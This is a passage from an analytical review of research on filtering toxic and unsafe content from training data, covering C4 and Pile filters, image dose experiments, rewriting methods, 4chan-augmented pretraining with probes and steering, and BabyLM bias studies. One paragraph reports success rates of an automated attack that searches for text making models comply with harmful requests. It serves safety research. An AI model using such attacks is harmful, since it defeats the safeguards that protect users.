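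This limit is tight. Documents with scores above 0.5 made up 19.3% of the Pile. If they had made up 29% of Common Crawl, about 1.5 times the overall share, dropping Common Crawl would have lowered their share of the training data only to 15.7%. Books is so small that removing it would have left the share above 13% even if every book had scored above 0.5. Common Crawl is large enough to have held all the high-scoring text, but then dropping it should have worked about as well as the filter did. Filtering individual documents is therefore a far better way to reduce toxic output than dropping whole sources.

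### A dose experiment with images

Longpre and colleagues never trained on a corpus free of toxic text, since even their strictest filter kept documents that scored up to 0.3. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) included a corpus with no images labelled unsafe, but it studied image generation rather than text. The researchers trained text-to-image models with 1.2 billion parameters on corpora with different proportions of unsafe images, such as those showing violence, nudity, weapons or self-harm. An automatic classifier, LlavaGuard, labelled 96,000 of their 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed those images for one model and duplicated them for others to reach 5% and 9.6%. They trained every model for 100,000 steps.

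They then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard rated the images for safety, and three other classifiers checked them. The table shows the percentage that LlavaGuard rated unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
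| 0% | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 25.3 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 26.6 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 28.2 | 1.0 | 29.9 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 29.2 | 0.5 | 32.2 |

Unsafe output rises with the dose and then levels off. The first 1.2% of unsafe images added four points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the relation with a saturating curve. If $p$ is the unsafe percentage of the training images, the percentage of unsafe output is

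$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

The curve starts at 16.6%, completes half its rise by a dose of 1.2%, and approaches a ceiling of about 27%. It has four parameters, and the seven models it was fitted to cover only four distinct doses, so its close fit is weak evidence that this is the right shape. The levelling off is clear from the raw numbers even without the curve.

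This may explain why removing the most toxic 2.3% of C4 did not reduce toxic output. If text behaves like images, toxic output falls steeply only as the amount of toxic text in the training data nears zero. A filter at 0.95 leaves a great deal of milder toxic text, so it has little effect. This pattern would also fit the continued gains from the strictest filters in the C4 series, though not the levelling off on the Pile.

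Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether unsafe output depends on the proportion of unsafe images or on their number. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of only one million, which raised the proportion to 9.6%, and unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A corpus of one million with the original 1.2% gave 21.5%, about the same as the full corpus. But all models trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller corpus repeated each image about eight times as often. To separate repetition from proportion, they trained another model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, which supports proportion as the deciding factor, though this was a single run.

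On safe prompts, the amount of filtering made no visible difference, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it has an effect only on adversarial prompts. Their test is too small to support that conclusion. With 1,000 safe prompts and a rate near 1%, each result is based on about ten images, so a halving of the rate would be hard to tell from chance. In language models, filtering C4 did reduce toxic continuations of harmless prompts, in a much larger test that sampled 25 continuations for each of tens of thousands of prompts.

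Repeat runs mostly support the main trend. With a second training seed (a different random starting point), the models with 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% unsafe images ended within half a point of the first set. In a larger repetition with five training seeds, the 0% model's averages ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, still below every average for the 1.2% model. However, for both models in the larger repetition, the five published results for the first training seed are identical to the five for the first image-generation seed. Independent runs would almost never produce such a match, so the smaller repetition is safer to rely on.

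### What is left when the dose is zero

A model trained without any images that LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images for about one prompt in six. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations for this remaining unsafe output.

The filter may have missed some unsafe images. When the researchers retrained the model on only the images that all four classifiers rated safe, the floor fell from 16.6% to 13.6%, which suggests that most of it has another cause. They also argue that missed images were far too rare to explain the floor, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged just 1.0% of the images in the original "clean" corpus. This argument is weaker, because their own curve implies that a 1% dose adds four or five points, so missed images could easily account for the three points that the stricter filter removed.

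The floor was higher, at 23.1%, for a model trained on 1.5 million real web images filtered with LlavaGuard. This suggests that the floor does not come only from traces of unsafe material that other image generators might have left in the synthetic training images.

The text encoder, a separate pretrained component that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, seems to contribute. The researchers kept it fixed throughout, so removing images could not change what it had learned elsewhere. When they replaced it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the unsafe rate that remained after filtering dropped to 9.6%. To find the unsafe content in the original encoder, they computed the average difference between its representations of unsafe and safe prompts and removed that direction from its output. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, so no single direction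 of this kind accounts for the encoder's contribution.

After ruling out other explanations, Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the image generator itself may assemble unsafe pictures from parts that are harmless separately, though they did not test this directly. For example, a model that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid has most of what it needs to draw a violent scene.

Classifier errors could also raise the measured rate of unsafe output that remains after filtering. For the same model, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier. LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the images from a quarter-trained version of the clean model, twice as many as from the finished one, and the researchers mention that it flags visual artefacts from excessive fine-tuning. Some of the images still flagged after filtering may therefore be badly rendered rather than unsafe.

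Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had passed as safe. Unsafe output rose for every model. At full corpus size it rose most for the model trained on no unsafe images, from 16.6% to 25.3%. A developer's real choice is between filtering the corpus and leaving it as it was, with 1.2% unsafe images. The gap between those two models shrank from about four percentage points to 1.3, so two thirds of the benefit of filtering disappeared. The researchers emphasise that the ranking of the models stayed the same and that the gap between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% unsafe images narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. They suspect that fine-tuning made the models better at realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

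It is uncertain how much of this applies to text. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, for instance, but it did reduce question-answering performance. A similar floor is plausible for language, since a model trained on ordinary words and descriptions of quarrels can produce an insult that was not in its training data. Nobody has measured this floor in a language model trained on text with no detectable toxicity.

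### Rewriting toxic text instead of removing it

If filters remove useful text along with the abuse, a developer might keep the documents and rewrite the offensive parts. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called HSPD, in *Detoxification for LLM*. HSPD instructs a language model to rewrite a toxic text harmlessly while keeping its meaning. At each token, it compares the model's predictions with those of a small model fine-tuned on hate speech. If the small model favours a token much more strongly, HSPD lowers that token's chance of selection. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens it suppresses, and the more strongly it does so.

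The method produces several candidates for each text and picks the one with the highest score

$$\lambda\,(1 - t) + (1 - \lambda)\,s$$

where $t$ is the candidate's toxicity according to the classifier Detoxify, $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the main experiment $\lambda$ was 0.5.

In Shao and colleagues' detailed results, HSPD reduced the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.54 to 0.18. Their headline figure understates this reduction because it starts from 0.42, which is the score of the two best rival methods, not of the untreated model. Most of the reduction came from the special decoding, since text rewritten by instruction alone lowered the score only to 0.48.

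Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, GPT2-XL and three models of about seven billion parameters, on rewritten entries from DynaHate. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on rewritten hate speech can make an existing model less toxic. They present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but whether a model pretrained on a rewritten corpus would produce as little toxic output remains untested.

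The treatment also made the models' writing more repetitive. For GPT2-XL, the proportion of distinct three-word sequences across its continuations fell from 0.46 to 0.22, and its text became less predictable to a second language model, usually a sign of lower fluency. The repetition may exaggerate the drop in toxicity, because toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations, and similar continuations offer fewer chances of a toxic one than varied ones do. The study also used Detoxify both to select the rewritten texts and to score the models trained on them.

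The experiment also did not compare rewriting with removal. That comparison would require training three models from scratch: one on the original corpus, one with the toxic documents filtered out and replaced, and one with the same documents rewritten. If rewriting preserves what is useful in those documents, the third model should match the second on toxic generation and beat it on question answering.

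### What developers filter

Longpre and colleagues collected developers' disclosures about 17 well-known language models with training data from 2018 to 2022, and they list a toxicity filter for only four. These filters were C4's word list for T5, safety classifiers for LaMDA, Google's SafeSearch filter for Chinchilla, and rules against pornography for BLOOM. For GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, they list a quality classifier but no toxicity filter. In their experiments on C4, quality filters raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, enough to cancel the benefit of a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.9.

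Safety scores for finished models do not isolate the effect of a data filter. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, states that the open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but Beam had also undergone safety post-training.

Image models provide some indirect evidence of selective filtering. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 openly available models released between late 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe images grew by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while hate and self-harm rose, as might happen if developers filtered out sexual images and little else. The rise could also have occurred because more capable models depict more of what a prompt asks for.

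Longpre and colleagues advise developers to use pretraining to protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity, because later methods can reduce its toxic output. Friedrich and colleagues argue that anyone who downloads an open model can remove safeguards that operate while it runs, and that changes made through training last longer. Their own results weaken that argument, because fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless pictures undid most of the gains from filtering the original corpus.

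## Why does filtering toxic text weaken a model's ability to recognise it?

Every toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried left models slightly worse at recognising toxic text. If this happened because the filtered training data was less varied, a developer could correct it by adding any other good text. But if a model needs examples of abuse to form a concept of it, the developer would have to include toxic text.

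### Possible causes and what they predict

Writing and recognising toxic text may depend on the same learned representation. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that encode properties of the text so far. Encoding that a forum quarrel is hostile helps the model predict the next word, because hostile words are then more likely. A classifier fine-tuned from the model starts with the same activations. If pretraining includes little toxic text, the model should learn to encode hostility less well and so be worse at both tasks, while adding toxic text should improve both.

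The filtered models may be worse at recognising toxic text because they learned from fewer distinct documents. If so, the damage should depend on how much text a filter removes, not on which text. Alternatively, toxicity filters may remove unusually useful text, in which case toxicity detection should rise and fall with unrelated skills such as question answering.

Another possible explanation is that the detection tests resemble the removed text. A model that has rarely seen the slang of a hate forum could misjudge posts written in it, even if its concept of toxicity were intact. If so, detection should worsen mainly on tests whose examples the filter would have removed.

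### What happens when filters remove other text

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for purposes other than removing toxic text. The table shows the effects of these filters as percentage changes from a model trained on unfiltered C4. The quality filters use the classifier that rates how closely a document resembles Wikipedia and books.

| Text removed from C4 | Share removed | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
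|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 7.8 | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Lowest quality, threshold 0.975 | 9.4 | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality, threshold 0.95 | 16.1 | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Lowest quality, threshold 0.9 | 26.7 | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Lowest quality, threshold 0.7 | 54.4 | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 26.7 | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

The amount of text removed cannot be the main cause. Two of these filters each removed 26.7% of C4, but detection improved when the low-quality text was removed and declined when the high-quality text was removed. The model trained on only 46% of the corpus had the best detection score of all.

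Removing the least toxic text increased toxic generation and improved detection, as we would expect if the two share a representation. Longpre and colleagues recommend this inverse filter to developers who want good detection. But their strictest quality filter improved detection slightly more and increased toxic output less. Better text in general seems to help a model recognise abuse. The quality filter probably did not work by raising the share of toxic text, because Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between documents rated high and low in quality. The inverse filter may also have worked partly by improving the overall quality of the text, since it improved question answering too.

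The last row of the table does not easily fit the idea of a shared representation. The model trained without the highest-quality text wrote more toxic text but was worse at recognising it. The shared representation may still exist, but other factors must also affect how often a model writes toxic text, such as how much polite prose it has learned to imitate.

The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the loss is specific to toxicity. Across the eleven classifier-based filters on C4, the change in detection correlates at 0.91 with the change in toxic generation and at 0.74 with the change in question answering. Excluding the strictest toxicity filter, an extreme case, lowers these correlations to 0.81 and 0.71. With so few models, the difference between the two correlations is only weak evidence that the loss is specific to toxicity.

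The individual changes are also small compared with the noise. Longpre and colleagues publish two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one in the toxicity series and one in the quality series. On Social Bias Frames the scores are 91.2 and 93.1, a larger gap than most of the filters produced. The averages over the four tests differ by at most 0.2 points, so the differences largely cancel out, but a 1% change in the average could still be chance.

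The idea that the tests resemble the removed text has less support. The real posts in Social Bias Frames are the sort of text a toxicity filter removes, but the strictest toxicity filter lowered scores on them by only 2%. Most of the loss came from the two rounds of DynaHate, the tests on which the unfiltered model scored lowest. Scores on these two tests also rose most with the strictest quality filter (2.9% and 3.7%, compared with less than half a percent for the other two). The simplest explanation is that hard tests reveal differences in pretraining that fine-tuning hides on easy tests.

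A more direct check would be to score every test example with Perspective API and see whether the filtered model's errors cluster among the examples the filter would have removed. Longpre and colleagues do not report this check.

### Entanglement in a toy model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to a fixed body of clean text to test whether a model trained on more toxic text would be easier to make polite afterwards. They drew partly on earlier work suggesting that post-training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but leaves them in place. They reasoned that if these mechanisms remain anyway, it would be better for them to be distinct enough to find and switch off.

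The argument starts from the idea that a network represents each feature of a text, such as its language or its hostility, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with four numbers has room for only four directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more than four features there, some of the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Li and colleagues measure how badly one feature overlaps with the rest. Write $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, as an arrow of length one. Its entanglement is

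$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between $v_i$ and the direction closest to lying along the same line. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares its line with another feature. Directions that point exactly opposite ways also score 1, because moving towards one is the same as moving away from the other.

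If three features share a plane and their directions are 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If the directions are at 0, 20 and 100 degrees, the third feature has an entanglement of 0.17 and the first two have 0.94. A network with limited room can therefore give one feature a clear direction by crowding others together.

Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction as it generates text, and entanglement gives it side effects. If the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech. With a cosine of 0.2, the same push moves them only 0.2 units away from informal speech.

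For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, a mathematical result known as the Welch bound limits how well a network can do:

$$\max_i E_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues tested a case with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which the bound is $\sqrt{8/44}$, or about 0.43. At least one of the 12 directions must be that entangled, however the network arranges them.

The network was a tiny transformer, the type used in most language models, with four layers and four numbers per activation. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, random processes that move among a set of symbols according to fixed probabilities. All three used the same four symbols but different probabilities, and each supplied four features. The researchers made one chain rarer than the other two by varying amounts and trained ten networks on each mixture.

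When the rare chain supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of around 0.8. Li and colleagues infer that training on a corpus with little toxic text, such as C4, may leave a model's representation of toxicity entangled with those of more common concepts.

Applying this result to toxic text is a large extrapolation, because nothing in the toy data was toxic or even meaningful. The experiment tested only the effect of rarity, so if the result carries over to language models, it should apply equally to other rare subjects, such as chess notation or medieval law. We also can't infer from it how much toxic text would be enough, since a network with thousands of dimensions has far more room than one with four.

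### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li and colleagues then trained language models from scratch with the OLMo 1B architecture. Their clean text was about 20 billion tokens of C4. Their toxic text was a collection of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the C4 text constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25%, which brought the largest corpus to 25.7 billion tokens. For each mixture they trained two models from different random seeds.

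The detection test gave each base model four worked examples and prompted it for a "yes" or "no" on whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The answers were scored against human ratings. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data rose. This result agrees with the filtering experiments and avoids two of their weaknesses, because the toxic text was added without removing clean text and there was no fine-tuning that could mask differences in pretraining.

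The models' general ability barely changed, with the average over eight standard benchmarks staying between 0.51 and 0.52 for all mixtures. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would give 25%, so any difference in general ability would be hard to see in models this weak. Even so, the models became better at detecting toxic text without a matching improvement in other skills, which is better evidence for a specific effect of toxic training text than any of the filtering results.

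The models trained on more 4chan text also trained on more tokens. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the MMLU comparison with equal numbers of tokens, but they do not describe doing the same for toxicity detection.

### What the probes found

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the representation itself. They passed 8,960 ToxiGen texts through a model and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token of each text. Attention heads are small units that carry information between positions in a text. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, the probe, to predict from its activations whether people had judged the text toxic. They trained on four fifths of the texts and measured accuracy on the rest.

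Average accuracy across heads was slightly higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering acts only on the best heads. The statistical test treats the heads as the sample, so it shows that these particular networks differ, but not how much the result would vary between training runs.

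The researchers also trained probes on a different dataset of labelled comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. This is weak evidence, since deciding which word fragments are toxic takes some judgement. The 4chan model's list also includes "Jew" and "Jews", which name a group of people and are not insults, so its toxicity direction may partly encode who a text is about.

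None of these tests measures entanglement. A probe can become more accurate because the model represents toxicity more separately from other features, or because it encodes toxicity more strongly along a direction that other features still share. Li and colleagues describe the representation in their larger models as less entangled, but they calculated entanglement only in the toy network.

### Is a model trained on toxic text easier to detoxify?

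The main experiment compared ways of making the models less toxic. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also measured the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model's general language ability.

One treatment was a prompt instructing the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. Another was steering at three strengths, applied to the 30 heads with the best probes. The other two were forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the answer that raters preferred in each pair.

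| Treatment | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: no 4chan | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
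| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was the more toxic of the two before treatment, by eight points on ToxiGen and fifteen on RealToxicityPrompts, but it was the less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score to 16.3, against 36.3 for the clean model, with almost no increase in loss. It also had lower toxicity scores than two earlier methods that label each training text with its toxicity. Those methods scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, with higher loss.

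Stronger steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strongest setting, the 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which makes each token about 46% less probable on average. The clean model's loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88, or about 24% less probable. Steering therefore raised the 4chan model's loss more, although it should have raised it less if toxicity were less entangled in that model.

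The same nominal steering strength may move activations further in one model than in the other, so it is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. Medium steering gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but had no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 against 13.3. It did have an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts with gentler steering, where both models could reach a score of about 20, but with a loss of 2.65 for the 4chan model and 2.72 for the clean one.

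Testing on ToxiGen may overstate the benefit of steering. Li and colleagues trained the probes for the attention heads on ToxiGen and mention no other data for choosing the heads and directions. They therefore probably fitted the steering to the kind of text they tested it on, and a model with better ToxiGen probes would benefit most. This would explain why, under weak steering, the 4chan model's score was less than half the clean model's on ToxiGen but only about a fifth lower on RealToxicityPrompts.

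The DPO and instruction results are more convincing because neither treatment uses the probes. DPO reduced the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.0, less than half the clean model's 29.7, with nearly the same loss. The instruction had no visible effect on the clean model with these prompts, but it almost halved the 4chan model's toxicity.

The model seems to have learned something from the 4chan text about what to avoid, because with the instruction its toxicity fell to 24.8, against 31.0 for a model that had never seen the forum. A model trained on two very different sources could learn them as separate styles, and it might simply treat a formal request for respectful language as a sign that the text is not from 4chan. That could lower its toxicity to the level of the model without 4chan data, but would not by itself lower it further.

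Supervised fine-tuning gained much less from the 4chan text, 1.7 points on ToxiGen and 2.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. The fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions, mathematics and code, and did not focus on toxicity. Training only on good answers may do little to teach a model to use its concept of bad ones, whereas DPO trains on both. This is a guess that Li and colleagues did not test.

Adding toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, although it stayed below that of the clean model. DPO's results levelled off between 10% and 15% and were worse at 20%. Perhaps the model already represents toxicity well enough by then, and further posts mainly make it more likely to write like them. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and corpora of this size, and advise developers to find their own figure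 by experiment.

Another test used 200 harmful requests and an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often on both models (80% and 82%). With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model with 4chan text in its training data. That is a difference of 15 requests, and strong steering was also the setting that most damaged the 4chan model's language.

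### How far the 4chan results extend

The models have one billion parameters and were trained on about 20 billion tokens, and the toxic text came from a single extreme forum. Apart from their toxicity, the forum's posts differ from C4 in being short, anonymous and largely political, and the groups its users attack most may overlap with the minority groups in ToxiGen. Familiarity with the subject could therefore explain some of the improvement in detection. A control model trained on only the forum's harmless posts, like the one in the Reddit experiment, could help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of toxicity.

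C4 is also less clean than was assumed in the 4chan experiment. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on C4 filtered with its original word list, the model still gave toxic continuations to about three quarters of toxic prompts. In their own version of C4, without the word list, a quarter of the documents had toxicity scores above 0.5. A developer who leaves a web corpus unfiltered may already have as much toxic text as a model can use. The 4chan experiment gives such a developer a reason to be careful about filtering, but it does not show that adding 4chan posts to an ordinary corpus would help.

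The benefit also depends on the treatment staying in place, since the untreated 4chan model is considerably more toxic than the clean one.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 4chan experiment by October 2026, but related work offers a possible explanation for its result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models could still tell medical from non-medical words almost as well as an unfiltered model. They argue that this does not contradict the findings on toxicity, because a model trained without medical text can identify medical words by their unfamiliarity. Toxic text is mostly made of familiar words and is toxic because of how they are combined, so unfamiliarity is a poor guide to toxicity.

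That argument fits ToxiGen, where almost no statement contains a slur. It also gives a reason why a model might need to see abuse to recognise it, since "people like them should go home" contains no word that a filter would remove from a corpus. If the argument is right, filtering should weaken a model's ability to recognise veiled insults more than its ability to recognise slurs. The filtering results do not clearly support this, since ToxiGen scores hardly fell, but fine-tuning on ToxiGen's very large set of examples may have hidden the difference.

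O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose a different distinction in *Deep Ignorance*. They found that filtering could keep a model ignorant of facts related to biological weapons, which seemed to conflict with the claim that bad data makes better models. They speculate that the claim holds for propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse, but not for precise knowledge. A model can learn a propensity from many kinds of text, so filtering rarely eliminates it, whereas particular scientific facts occur in few documents. Both papers offer these distinctions as hypotheses that fit the existing results, and neither tested them by training models on varying amounts of toxic text.

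### Can a model recognise toxic text without writing it?

Steering suggests that the abilities to recognise and to write toxic text do not share a representation completely, so a developer may be able to keep the first without the second. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) describes steering the assistant model Gemma-2-2B-IT away from toxic output and then asking it questions about toxic concepts. The model still answered coherently, apart from some toxic words that the steering had altered. Answering a few questions is easier than sorting thousands of posts, and Li and colleagues did not test whether their steered models could still detect toxicity. But the result is consistent with the idea that both abilities draw on the same knowledge of abuse, while a later step controls whether the model writes it.

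A developer can also use separate models to generate text and to detect toxicity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits several content filters, including HateBERT, an existing language model that was trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. That further training specialised it for detecting hateful text. For a moderation service, a separate detector like this removes much of the conflict between clean output and good detection, but it does not help a general assistant that has to judge for itself whether a user's message is abusive.

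## Does removing toxic text or a particular source reduce social bias?

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found that deleting toxic sentences from a small training corpus reduced a model's bias more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences did. But a filter that looks for insults could still leave most stereotypes in place, because a text can call women bad at mathematics without using a rude word. Other researchers have changed the politics or the gender balance of the training text and found that inoffensive text also affects bias. Filters can even increase bias, because they sometimes remove harmless text by or about minorities.

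### Deleting and rewriting toxic sentences

BabyLMs are language models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child may have encountered by the age of 13. Their corpus combines children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and transcripts of adults talking to children. Two classifiers labelled 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues read 200 of the labelled sentences and judged the vast majority to be toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language.

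The researchers trained one model on the original corpus and three more on altered versions. For the first version, the language model Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the toxic sentences, and the researchers discarded the 0.42% of sentences it could not clean up. For the second, they deleted every toxic sentence. For the third, they kept the toxic sentences and deleted an equal number of harmless ones.

All the models learned by guessing hidden words in a sentence, as the older model BERT did. The comparison covers 140,000 training steps, or about 20 passes through the original corpus. Deleting 3.39% of the sentences raises this to about 20.7 passes, so the models trained on each remaining sentence almost equally often.

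The bias score is the average of scores on CrowS-Pairs, a paired-sentence test, and StereoSet, which makes similar comparisons between words. The performance score is the average of three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Trhlik and colleagues plot both scores over training and describe the results without giving numbers.

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences rewritten | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
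| Toxic sentences deleted | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| As many harmless sentences deleted | Smaller fall, if any | Slightly lower |

The last row matters because any treatment that damages a model's language may also lower its bias score. A model has to learn a good deal of language before it can learn stereotypes, and Trhlik and colleagues found that performance and bias correlated at 0.83 in nine BabyLMs and 0.75 in 16 standard models. Deleting toxic sentences did some damage, but deleting harmless sentences did the same damage without lowering bias as much. Something about the toxic sentences must therefore have contributed to bias, since neither the weaker performance nor the smaller corpus can explain the whole effect.

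If removing toxic sentences reduces bias, the cause may be the loss of statements about social groups rather than the loss of toxicity. Abuse often targets people for their gender, race or religion, so toxic sentences probably mention these groups more often than harmless ones do. A stricter control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

The rewriting result also complicates the idea that toxicity causes bias, because if offensive wording were the cause, rewriting should have worked nearly as well as deletion. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama's own style and biases may have entered the corpus. Or the stereotypes may have survived the rewriting, since Llama was instructed to remove toxicity without changing the meaning. A sentence that insults women for being bad drivers can be reworded politely and still claim that women drive badly. A researcher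 could test whether Llama's style was responsible by having Llama rewrite the same number of harmless sentences and checking whether bias rises.

Rewriting slightly improved performance and deletion slightly reduced it, which fits the idea behind Shao and colleagues' rewriting method. But the tests covered grammar and simple knowledge, and the researchers did not measure how much toxic text the models produced.

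The difference between the two kinds of deletion appears to rest on one model for each, so it is uncertain how much these results would vary between training runs. Trhlik and colleagues report repeat runs only for a separate experiment on gender balance, where four random seeds gave similar curves. If the results of toxicity removal vary as little, the difference is probably real.

### What a small corpus cannot show

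Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text as a BabyLM. This difference matters especially for groups that the BabyLM corpus rarely mentions. Words related to Muslims make up 0.007% of that corpus, or about 7,000 words, and words related to Jews about 8,000. A few hundred hostile sentences could strongly affect what a model learns about either group. A much larger corpus would also contain a great deal of neutral text about them, so deleting the hostile sentences might have less effect.

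Trhlik and colleagues offer some evidence that small models are a fair substitute for larger ones. They applied about eight existing methods for reducing bias to both BERT and a BabyLM, and compared the resulting changes in bias and performance. The changes in the two models had a canonical correlation of 0.98. This statistic is calculated using whatever weighting of bias and performance makes the two models agree best, so with only about eight methods it would be fairly high even by chance. They also applied all of the methods after pretraining, so the two models could still respond differently to a change in their pretraining data.

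The bias tests are also narrow. They compare the probabilities of short texts, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that these scores correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks. So a lower score does not show that a model would, for example, treat job applicants more fairly. The researchers recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which others should then test on larger models.

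### Changing the gender balance of the text

Researchers can also change one attribute of the training text, such as which gender it mentions, while keeping the same sources. This is more specific than Isonuma and Titov's estimate of a whole dataset's influence on gender bias. An early example is *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models for studying how behaviour develops with training and size. It swapped gendered pronouns in the training text and compared the resulting models with the originals.

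To measure the effect, they adapted WinoBias, the test of stereotypes about jobs. They used only its stereotyped sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two pronouns for a given occupation. They also checked whether the swap had damaged the models' general ability, and found that accuracy did not drop much on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

The adapted test has a weakness when the training data changes how common each pronoun is. If half the stereotyped answers are "he" and half are "she", a model that always chose "she" would pick the stereotyped pronoun half the time, as would a model with no stereotypes about jobs. Separate scores for the two pronouns would distinguish the two models.

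Swapping every gendered word can also teach the model the opposite stereotype. If every "he" became "she" and vice versa, a corpus in which most mechanics are men would become one in which most are women. A researcher can avoid this by keeping each original sentence and adding a swapped copy, so that both genders appear equally often in the same contexts.

In the BabyLM corpus, male words were twice as common as female ones (2.07% of all words, against 1.03%). In 2026, Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus enlarged with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates.

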